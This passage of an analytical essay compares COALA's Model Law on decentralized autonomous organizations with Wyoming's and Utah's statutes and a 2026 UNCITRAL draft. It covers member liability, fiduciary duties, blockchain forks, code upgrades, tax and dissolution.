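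Article 5(4) partly fills the gap, because a Member who deceives a creditor is liable for her own wrong. But the creditor would have to prove that wrong and the loss it caused, whereas piercing the veil could make the Member liable for the DAO's debts.

Wyoming's DAO LLC takes its liability rules from ordinary company law. Under Wyoming Statutes' *Liability of Members and Managers* (2022), a company's debts, "whether arising in contract, tort or otherwise", are solely its own and do not pass to members merely because they act as members. Courts can make exceptions, but the legislature limited these after a state supreme court decision against Greenhunter Energy, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *LLC member and manager liability* (2016). IncNow's *Wyoming Supreme Court Makes Piercing Single Member LLC Veil More Difficult* (2016) quotes the new wording, under which courts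 may consider only listed factors, including fraud and inadequate capital, and no single factor "except fraud" is enough to hold members liable.

In Wyoming, A and B would not become liable just by voting to ignore the $1,000,000 judgment. But if they had emptied the treasury to cheat the creditor, the fraud alone could be enough to make them liable. The Model Law is stricter than Wyoming law about openly refusing to pay a judgment and, as written, more lenient about fraud.

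### Duties and representatives

A fiduciary must act in someone else's best interest, as a company director must for the company. Under Article 15, Developers, Members, Participants and Legal Representatives are not fiduciaries merely because of their role. They become fiduciaries if they present themselves as such or the By-Laws make them so, and a court can still impose duties on someone who has behaved unconscionably. The drafters based this rule on lack of control, since a blockchain developer cannot force anyone to install new code and one Member among thousands rarely decides anything alone.

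This reasoning is weakest for Administrators, because a DAO appoints them to exercise discretion. Article 15 does not name them, an omission that may be accidental but makes some sense. However, the executive summary lists them among those who should not automatically become fiduciaries, and UNCITRAL interprets the article as covering them. If the translators appointed an Administrator to choose designers and she gave every job to her husband, she could rely on the summary, while the others could argue that the drafters left Administrators out because they resemble directors.

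Wyoming's 2021 statute also imposes no fiduciary duties on members of a DAO LLC by default, but it still binds them to an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. The Model Law has no equivalent minimum for Members.

A smart contract cannot sign an office lease on paper, so Article 14 of the Model Law lets a DAO appoint a Legal Representative for tasks off the blockchain. The DAO publishes the authorization with a cryptographic proof, such as a message signed by a quorum of authorized signers. A landlord can then check that the authorization is still valid. The representative may live anywhere. In Wyoming, the company's articles and operating agreement serve as statements of authority.

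Appointing a representative is optional under Article 14, although the drafters write in their commentary on Article 4 that one "will be appointed" for disputes that arbitration cannot resolve. If the DAO never appoints one, a court could have nobody to address. Article 14(4) also frees representatives from personal liability for acts done on the DAO's behalf, without the exception for wrongdoing that applies to Members. A representative who lied to the landlord about the treasury might cite this as a defence, though a court could well decide that the lie was not an act done on the DAO's behalf.

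### When the blockchain splits

A hard fork is an incompatible change to a blockchain's software. If some users reject it, the chain can split in two, with a copy of every DAO on each side that has the same Members and token balances. Choi and colleagues see little difficulty with on-chain assets, because each copy can manage its own, but a duplicated token may not keep its value on both chains. For example, a company that issues a token redeemable for one dollar still has only one dollar to pay out after the split.

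When a blockchain splits, a building owned by a DAO is not duplicated, so both copies of the DAO may claim it. Article 16 gives it by default to the copy on the Majority Chain, the version that more than half of the blockchain's validators accept. When the majority is not obvious, the commentary suggests looking at which chain has more computing power or deposits securing it, more support from services such as exchanges, a higher market value, wider recognition in the community, and the backing of the trademark's owner. The drafters do not rank these factors, so a land registry could have to choose between a chain with the higher market value and one backed by the trademark's owner.

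The DAO can instead choose the Minority Chain by passing a proposal and announcing it publicly. This works well if the DAO votes before the split. After the split there are two DAOs, and each can pass a valid proposal awarding itself the building. Article 16 does not specify whose vote counts.

A DAO may also divide into two legal entities if it announces a definite division of its off-chain assets. The article does not require the DAO to divide its debts, so one entity could take a $2 million building while the bank that financed it argued with both over who owed the mortgage.

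Wyoming's DAO statute has no rule on forks, but it needs one less than the COALA Model Law does. A DAO LLC remains a single company on the state's register however many copies of its contract exist, so it keeps its property after a fork. Its members might still disagree about which copy of the code governs them.

### Upgrades, migration and failure

Under Article 17, a DAO that changes its code keeps its legal personality and limited liability only if the new code still meets all the formation conditions, including the security review. If the DAO migrates to a contract at a new address, it must also announce the move publicly. The new DAO inherits the old one's rights and obligations, so creditors can still claim what they are owed.

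A DAO that breaks these rules loses its protection as soon as the change is made, with no grace period. Suppose the translators discover a thief draining their treasury. They would lose the money if they waited for an audit and a bug bounty, but if they skip both and install a fix within the hour, their DAO may stop being a legal person.

Article 18 might protect Members and Participants from personal liability when a bug or an attack disables a DAO or fundamentally changes how it works. The DAO keeps its legal personality and limited liability as far as necessary to protect them. But the drafters do not explain how this fits with the automatic loss under Article 17, or whether a DAO that survives only "to the extent necessary" could still sue an attacker who stole from it.

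The people who deployed or upgraded the code may be liable for the failure if they acted in manifest bad faith or with gross negligence, but not if they made an ordinary mistake. If a programmer skips every test, twenty translators vote for her upgrade and someone else activates it, the article does not specify which of them upgraded the DAO. The commentary refers more broadly to anyone with decision-making authority. It also says that decisions should be made in the DAO's best interests, which sounds much like the fiduciary duty that Article 15 does not presume.

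Wyoming relies on filings instead. All of a DAO LLC's smart contracts must be upgradable, which makes repairs possible, and the company must amend its articles whenever it changes the contracts. Since a 2023 amendment to the law, it must also amend its articles when the contracts' public identifier changes. A DAO that updates its code every month must therefore file twelve amendments a year, though the DAO statute does not make limited liability depend on these filings.

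In Wyoming, code overrides the articles except on the company's name, its declaration that it is a DAO, the notice to members and the contract identifier. So if a bug gave one member ten times the votes promised in the articles, she could argue that the extra votes were valid until someone fixed it. She would have a weaker case under the Model Law. Article 19 lists the sources that govern a DAO, beginning with its By-Laws, and omits code, which suggests that the By-Laws should prevail over code, although Article 4 leaves the question open.

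### Tax

Article 20 treats a DAO as a pass-through entity, which pays no tax itself. Its realized gains count as its Members' gains, in proportion to their tokens, and each Member declares them where they are tax resident. This is a substantive rule that an enacting state would have to adopt or reject, although UNCITRAL describes the Model Law as leaving tax to domestic law. The drafters chose pass-through treatment because Members have a tax residence, while an unregistered DAO has no obvious one.

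Members may owe tax on money they have not received. If the translators' DAO makes a taxable gain of $90,000 and keeps it for the next project, each member must declare $3,000 without having received any cash to pay the tax. The rule also assumes that votes and profits go together, although Choi and colleagues point out elsewhere that a DAO can separate them. A Member whose tokens carry only votes could be taxed on gains that belong economically to someone else.

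When a Member is a DAO, the gains pass on until they reach a taxable person, which never happens if two DAOs own all of each other's tokens. Wyoming's DAO statute does not address tax, so general state and federal law applies.

### How a DAO ends

The Model Law has no rules on dissolution or liquidation. The drafters had seen too few real cases in 2021 and thought that model provisions would be "largely speculative". Article 6(3) does prevent a Member from forcing a DAO to dissolve for not returning her contribution, and Wyoming has the same rule.

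A Wyoming DAO LLC also dissolves when its fixed term expires, its members vote to dissolve it, an event named in its code or governing documents occurs, or it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. The Wyoming Legislature added the departure of all members as a further ground in 2022. Interested parties can petition a court on any of these grounds or when no natural person is in control.

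The difference matters to the creditor who received $300,000 of a $1,000,000 judgment. Under the Model Law, the empty DAO can remain on the blockchain indefinitely, still owing $700,000, and no article provides for anyone to look for other assets or divide them among creditors. Under Article 19, the creditor would have to turn to the enacting state's general business law, which legislators generally wrote for centralized organizations, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge.

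## How the Model Law was criticized and what lawmakers did with it

In January 2022, seven months after COALA published the Model Law, Wyoming legislators were revising their DAO statute. LexDAO (2022), a nonprofit association of "legal engineers" who build tools for DAOs, wrote to the committee in charge and proposed a clause on regulatory equivalence. The letter cited the Model Law and the article on alegality by De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers.

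Under the clause, a smart contract could replace a requirement of Wyoming's company law if it supplied the same information and a registration agent certified that it served the same function or intent. LexDAO gave the example of the statement of authority, a filing that shows who may act for a company. It had advised a DAO with more than 12,000 members. If only 1% of them dealt with banks or outside contractors, about 120 people would need statements, and the DAO would have to update the statements as people rotated in and out. The DAO's shared wallet already recorded each change on a public blockchain, so LexDAO wanted certified software to be accepted in place of the filings.

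This was a much smaller step than the Model Law. LexDAO kept registration, applied equivalence to one requirement at a time and had a registration agent check each substitution, though the agent may know little about software.

LexDAO also attached a page from *Rule Making in the Digital Economy* (2019) by Andrej Savin of Copenhagen Business School, which only partly supports its case. Savin thinks functional equivalence is useful for finding the rule that applies online. But if traditional law would make an innovative service impossible or seriously hamper it, Savin would generally have lawmakers write a new framework. Savin was discussing digital services in the European Union, before the Model Law existed. Still, COALA's drafters argue that compulsory registration would destroy something essential about DAOs. By Savin's reasoning, that supports creating an openly new legal form rather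 than treating DAOs as equivalent to companies.

LexDAO's clause seems not to have become law. LexDAO also wanted unchangeable contracts to be the default, because an upgrade can introduce a flaw. It cited the lending service Compound, which it said had lost about $50 million that way in 2021. The legislature's 2022 act instead required all of a DAO LLC's contracts to be modifiable.

### Questions from officials

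The drafters took public questions in 2022 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting. The captions in IGF's *Model Law on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2022) are rough, but the main exchanges are clear. De Filippi said the primary aim was to start a conversation with regulators and policymakers, and that COALA was already revising the text.

Saint Helena, a British territory in the South Atlantic, was about to start work on DAO legislation. Michael Henning, a finance lawyer for its government, objected that without registration, anyone dealing with a DAO would have to keep checking whether it still met the conditions. A dispute might also depend on whether it had met them months or years earlier. If the translators' landlord sued in November over a lease signed in January, for example, the court would need to know whether, in January, the DAO's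 contact channel had worked and its By-Laws had been online. The blockchain would show what the code was then, but not necessarily what was on the website.

Silke Noa Elrifai, another of the drafters, said the text could be slightly amended and suggested that DAOs display proof of compliance on their interfaces. De Filippi replied that other unincorporated entities with legal personality raise the same problem. She proposed that an outside authority continuously check DAOs and certify those that qualified. People could then decide how much risk to take, and someone planning a million-dollar transaction could insist on a certificate first. She also expected "DAO factories" to emerge and produce standardized DAOs that met the requirements by design. But she would not make registration compulsory, because that would force DAOs to incorporate and give up their transnational status.

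De Filippi's proposal sensibly scales the amount of checking to the size of the deal. But a customer in a million-dollar deal could still lose in court because the certificate would not be binding. Even if a factory standardized the code, members could still ignore messages or let their By-Laws go out of date.

A former UN auditor who worked on technology for the UN pension fund asked whether the security review was a single check before launch or a continuing duty. The auditor added that a blockchain also depends on hardware, so a sound contract might run on an unsound network. Elrifai admitted that the quality of the blockchain "didn't cross our mind". She read the text as requiring an audit at the start and another after each update, but favoured a continuing duty. She also said that mathematical verification was feasible only for very simple contracts and could cost millions of dollars,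 which leaves most DAOs with the audit and bug bounty.

Mannan said the exceptions to limited liability had caused "a really heated discussion". He described the rule on Members who vote to defy a judgment as a compromise, and compared a Member with many votes to a majority shareholder, who has more influence and so should bear more responsibility. The chair of an OECD working party on responsible business asked whether the drafters had considered human rights and the environment. Mannan answered that possible environmental harm was one reason they had dealt with tort liability.

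Henning also asked about insolvency, because Saint Helena lacked the resources and expertise to wind up a DAO on its own. Elrifai said the drafters had not yet agreed on an approach. Another speaker, probably Mannan, said they had discussed liquidation at length while drafting and might return to it in a second version.

### Utah keeps registration

At the next year's forum, two of the drafters said Utah was the only jurisdiction that had implemented the Model Law. According to IGF's *Implementation of the DAO Model Law* (2023), Elrifai said Utah had adopted it "wholesale, with a few exceptions". Fatemeh Fannizadeh explained that the state had adapted the text to its own legal system and required DAOs to register and name a registered agent there. De Filippi did not speak at this session.

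"Wholesale" overstates what Utah adopted. Utah borrowed much of the text but left out recognition without registration, which Fannizadeh herself described as central to the Model Law. Its main idea therefore went untested there. According to the drafters, the thirty translators could have met all eleven conditions and still gained nothing from Utah's act until they registered.

Fannizadeh added that Australia had analysed the Model Law, that it had appeared in official work in the United Kingdom, and that Saint Helena and New Hampshire were considering it. Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates, later adopted some similar conditions, although this does not show that it borrowed them from COALA. According to UNCITRAL, its 2024 regulations require a permissionless ledger and open-source code, but also registration, a licence and a nonprofit purpose.

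The drafters explained in several ways why states would not give up registration. Elrifai suspected that tax was the unspoken reason. Mannan said that incorporation fees had come up "again and again" in discussions about turning the Model Law into national law, and he suggested that unregistered DAOs might pay the fees from a shared pool of assets. Governments also disagreed about who should check the conditions. Some were content to rely on a private body, while others wanted one that the state trusted.

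This is a problem for regulatory equivalence because registration has more than one purpose. A public blockchain doesn't collect fees or show a tax office whom to ask for a return. Mannan conceded that meeting a policy objective was not sufficient and that future work would have to address the financial side. Fannizadeh said the drafters had not covered tax satisfactorily either.

### Transparency and privacy

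Elrifai, who helped draft the Model Law, made a more fundamental criticism of it. She said the transparency it relies on had harmed the people who work for DAOs, because anyone can see what they earn. Rick Dudley, another drafter, runs a company that is paid on the blockchain. He told the 2023 session that he passed the money through Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between sender and recipient, to keep his employees' pay private. He kept records so he could explain the payments to a regulator.

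Elrifai wanted to restore some privacy to the Model Law. One possible tool was the privacy pool, which hides transactions but lets users show on request that their money is not connected to restricted funds. This might satisfy a regulator but would be less useful to the translators' designer, who wants to see the treasury before accepting a job. Hiding more in a second version would also weaken the drafters' case for doing without registration and minimum capital.

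The speakers also differed on what legislators should do in the meantime. Fannizadeh preferred sandboxes to rushed regulation, while Dudley thought existing rules already covered nearly everything DAOs do. Mannan warned that courts would not wait for legislators and that an appeal ruling could set an unhelpful precedent. Elrifai asked states that rejected the Model Law to at least stop treating DAOs by default as general partnerships or unincorporated associations whose members are each liable for everything. That change would remove the translators' worst risk, but their DAO still could not rent an office.

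The second version had not appeared by March 2024, when an online edition on GitHub invited contributions to the existing text. That edition was a work in progress, numbered 1.0.1.

### The UNCITRAL review

In May 2026 UNCITRAL's secretariat published a review of DAO laws and a draft model law. UNCITRAL explains in a separate note that the secretariat had limited capacity and hired a consultant, Mariana de la Roche Wills, to do the work. Several outside experts reviewed and contributed to it.

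De la Roche Wills calls the Model Law a "sophisticated and technology-neutral articulation of functional equivalence". She values that it recognizes unregistered DAOs and uses disclosure in place of incorporation. But "technology-neutral" is hard to defend, because the Model Law excludes permissioned blockchains and Elrifai told the 2022 session that it was written largely with Ethereum in mind. De la Roche Wills also observes in the review that supposedly neutral DAO laws, including COALA's, tend to assume a public blockchain.

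Her main finding is that no jurisdiction has made DAOs a wholly new kind of legal person. Some, such as Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, adapt an existing legal form by statute. In Estonia and the Cayman Islands, DAOs use ordinary companies or foundation companies as "wrappers", and their on-chain votes have no legal effect by themselves. Malta certifies a DAO's technology without making the DAO a legal person.

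Ras Al Khaimah is the hardest case for this finding. De la Roche Wills describes its DAO Association as a "bespoke organizational form" that does not adapt an existing structure, but still counts it as a type of association. Whether she is right depends on how different a legal form must be to count as wholly new. The review also omits Utah, the only place where legislators had enacted most of the Model Law, according to the drafters.

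She argues from this finding that states should coordinate legal effects instead of legal forms. Suppose one country treats DAOs as companies, another as associations, and a third has no DAO statute. Making all three adopt the same legal form would mean changing rules on insolvency, court procedure and company law that differ for good domestic reasons. They could more easily agree that a DAO meeting certain conditions can sign a contract, own property and go to court, whatever each country calls it.

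She supports this with expert round tables held in Washington and Rome in late 2025, where participants considered full harmonization impractical in the near term. She co-edited the reports of both meetings, so they are not independent evidence. Utah, which she does not discuss, is arguably better evidence, because its legislature liked most of the Model Law but still insisted on its own registration system.

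The review is less reliable on what the Model Law contains. Besides the mistakes already noted about open-source licences and tax, it states that COALA sets no minimum membership, although Article 4(1)(h) requires at least one Member at all times. It also cites Article 18 on the winding down of a DAO, but that article covers technical failures. These errors make the Model Law look more permissive and more complete than it is, so a legislator who relied on the review might not realize how many conditions an unregistered DAO must meet.

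### Who would qualify under the UN draft

The draft model law attached to the review (the UN draft) is a consultant's text, which the Commission has not adopted. Like COALA's text, it would let unregistered DAOs qualify. Article 6 sets four conditions:

1. The DAO has constitutive documents that state its name or identifier, its purpose and its governance rules, with a plain-language description of any rules written in code.
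2. An independent person can verify how it makes decisions, who may act for it and whether a particular decision followed the rules.
3. Interested parties can find this information and a way to contact the DAO.
4. The DAO either exists under some state's law or has "sufficient organizational continuity and legal accountability" through its own governance.

The translators could probably meet the first three conditions in a few days. They would not need an audit, open-source code or a graphical interface. The fourth is less predictable because the UN draft does not define "sufficient". A court could accept two years of regular votes and a working contact address, or it could demand a named person who is accountable for the DAO.

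Under Article 8(3), governance need not run on a public ledger if the people affected can see and authenticate the records. A DAO on a private blockchain could therefore qualify, although the Model Law excludes such DAOs. Article 8(3) also requires a distributed ledger or something equivalent and cites Article 1(b) as the source of this requirement, but Article 1(b) does not contain it.

The translators' group would probably not qualify as a DAO under the UN draft either if its treasurer held the only key to its money. The draft defines a DAO as able to carry out decisions without anyone's discretion at the final step, but the treasurer could refuse to pay. It also requires rules that do not depend on "centralized control by a single person or entity". A court could decide that the translator with 70% of the tokens has such control, or that the rules meet the requirement because they work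 the same way whoever owns the votes. The Model Law settles this by allowing concentrated ownership.

Article 10 gives a qualifying DAO the power to make contracts, hold separate assets and take part in lawsuits, even if no state regards it as a legal person. The translators could rent their office and sue the designer. But the UN draft applies only in "cross-border contexts", a term it does not define. It would presumably cover a group from nine countries, but might not cover one whose members, landlord and customers all live in Lyon.

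Henning's objection about certainty also applies to the UN draft, but less strongly. Under Article 4, someone who knows that a DAO doesn't meet the conditions and keeps dealing with it without giving notice cannot later use the defect to escape an obligation. Under Article 23, a DAO that stops meeting the conditions loses recognition only if it fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time after notice. If the translators installed an emergency fix during a theft, they might automatically lose their protection under the Model Law, but not under the UN draft.

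### Liability under the UN draft

Article 18 separates the DAO's assets from those of its members and participants. Article 19 protects both groups from the DAO's debts, but not from liability for their own torts, frauds, crimes or personal guarantees, or for acts outside the DAO's governance rules. A court may also hold them liable if the claimant proves that the DAO operated for fraudulent purposes or that someone abused the separation of assets to evade legal obligations.

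The UN draft thus has the fraud exception that the Model Law's Article 5 lacks. It has no special rule for members who vote to defy a judgment, so A and B, who refused to pay $1,000,000, would be liable only if an exception applied. A court might well find that they had abused the separation of assets. It could find the same if they had stayed away from the vote or emptied the treasury first, tactics that the Model Law's narrower rule does not cover. But Article 19 does not specify how much each would owe, or whether C, who voted to pay, would also be liable.

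De la Roche Wills argues in the review that a UN text should avoid a uniform liability regime, but Article 19 comes close to one. A state that holds members of an association liable for its debts would have to change its law for any DAO that qualified.

| | Model Law | UN draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered DAOs | Qualify if they meet eleven conditions | Qualify if they meet four conditions, one of them undefined |
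| Ledger | Permissionless blockchain | Public or private |
| Code | Open source, with a security review | Public reference to the code; no audit |
| Voting to defy a judgment | Liability in proportion to governance rights | No special rule; a court may find abuse |
| Fraud | No exception in Article 5 | Express exception |
| Tax | Members pay on the DAO's gains | Left to each state |
| Falling short after a code change | Immediate loss of protection | Loss after notice and time to fix the problem |

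The UN draft leaves insolvency to national law but offers a limited remedy for abandoned DAOs. If a DAO's governance has permanently lost the ability to dissolve it, and no national law can force its dissolution, a creditor or member may ask a court to end the DAO's recognition and distribute whatever assets the court can reach. The creditor still owed $700,000 could use this remedy if the members had lost their keys, but apparently not if they were able to vote and didn't.

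### What the Commission had to decide

In a note for the Commission's session of 29 June to 10 July 2026, UNCITRAL's secretariat suggested that the Commission consider asking for more preparatory work with a wider group of experts, and for coordination with the Hague Conference on Private International Law, which works on conflicts between national laws. The secretariat also suggested inviting interested jurisdictions to assess how they would implement a model text, but it did not ask the Commission to adopt the UN draft.

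The secretariat left open whether the result should be a model law, and mentioned a legislative guide or a set of guiding principles as alternatives. In 2022, Mannan had similarly asked the IGF audience whether COALA should replace its Model Law with a guide or seek a binding convention. A guide would let states such as Utah take the parts they wanted. A convention would bind the states that ratified it to common rules, but the drafters had not yet persuaded any state to drop registration.
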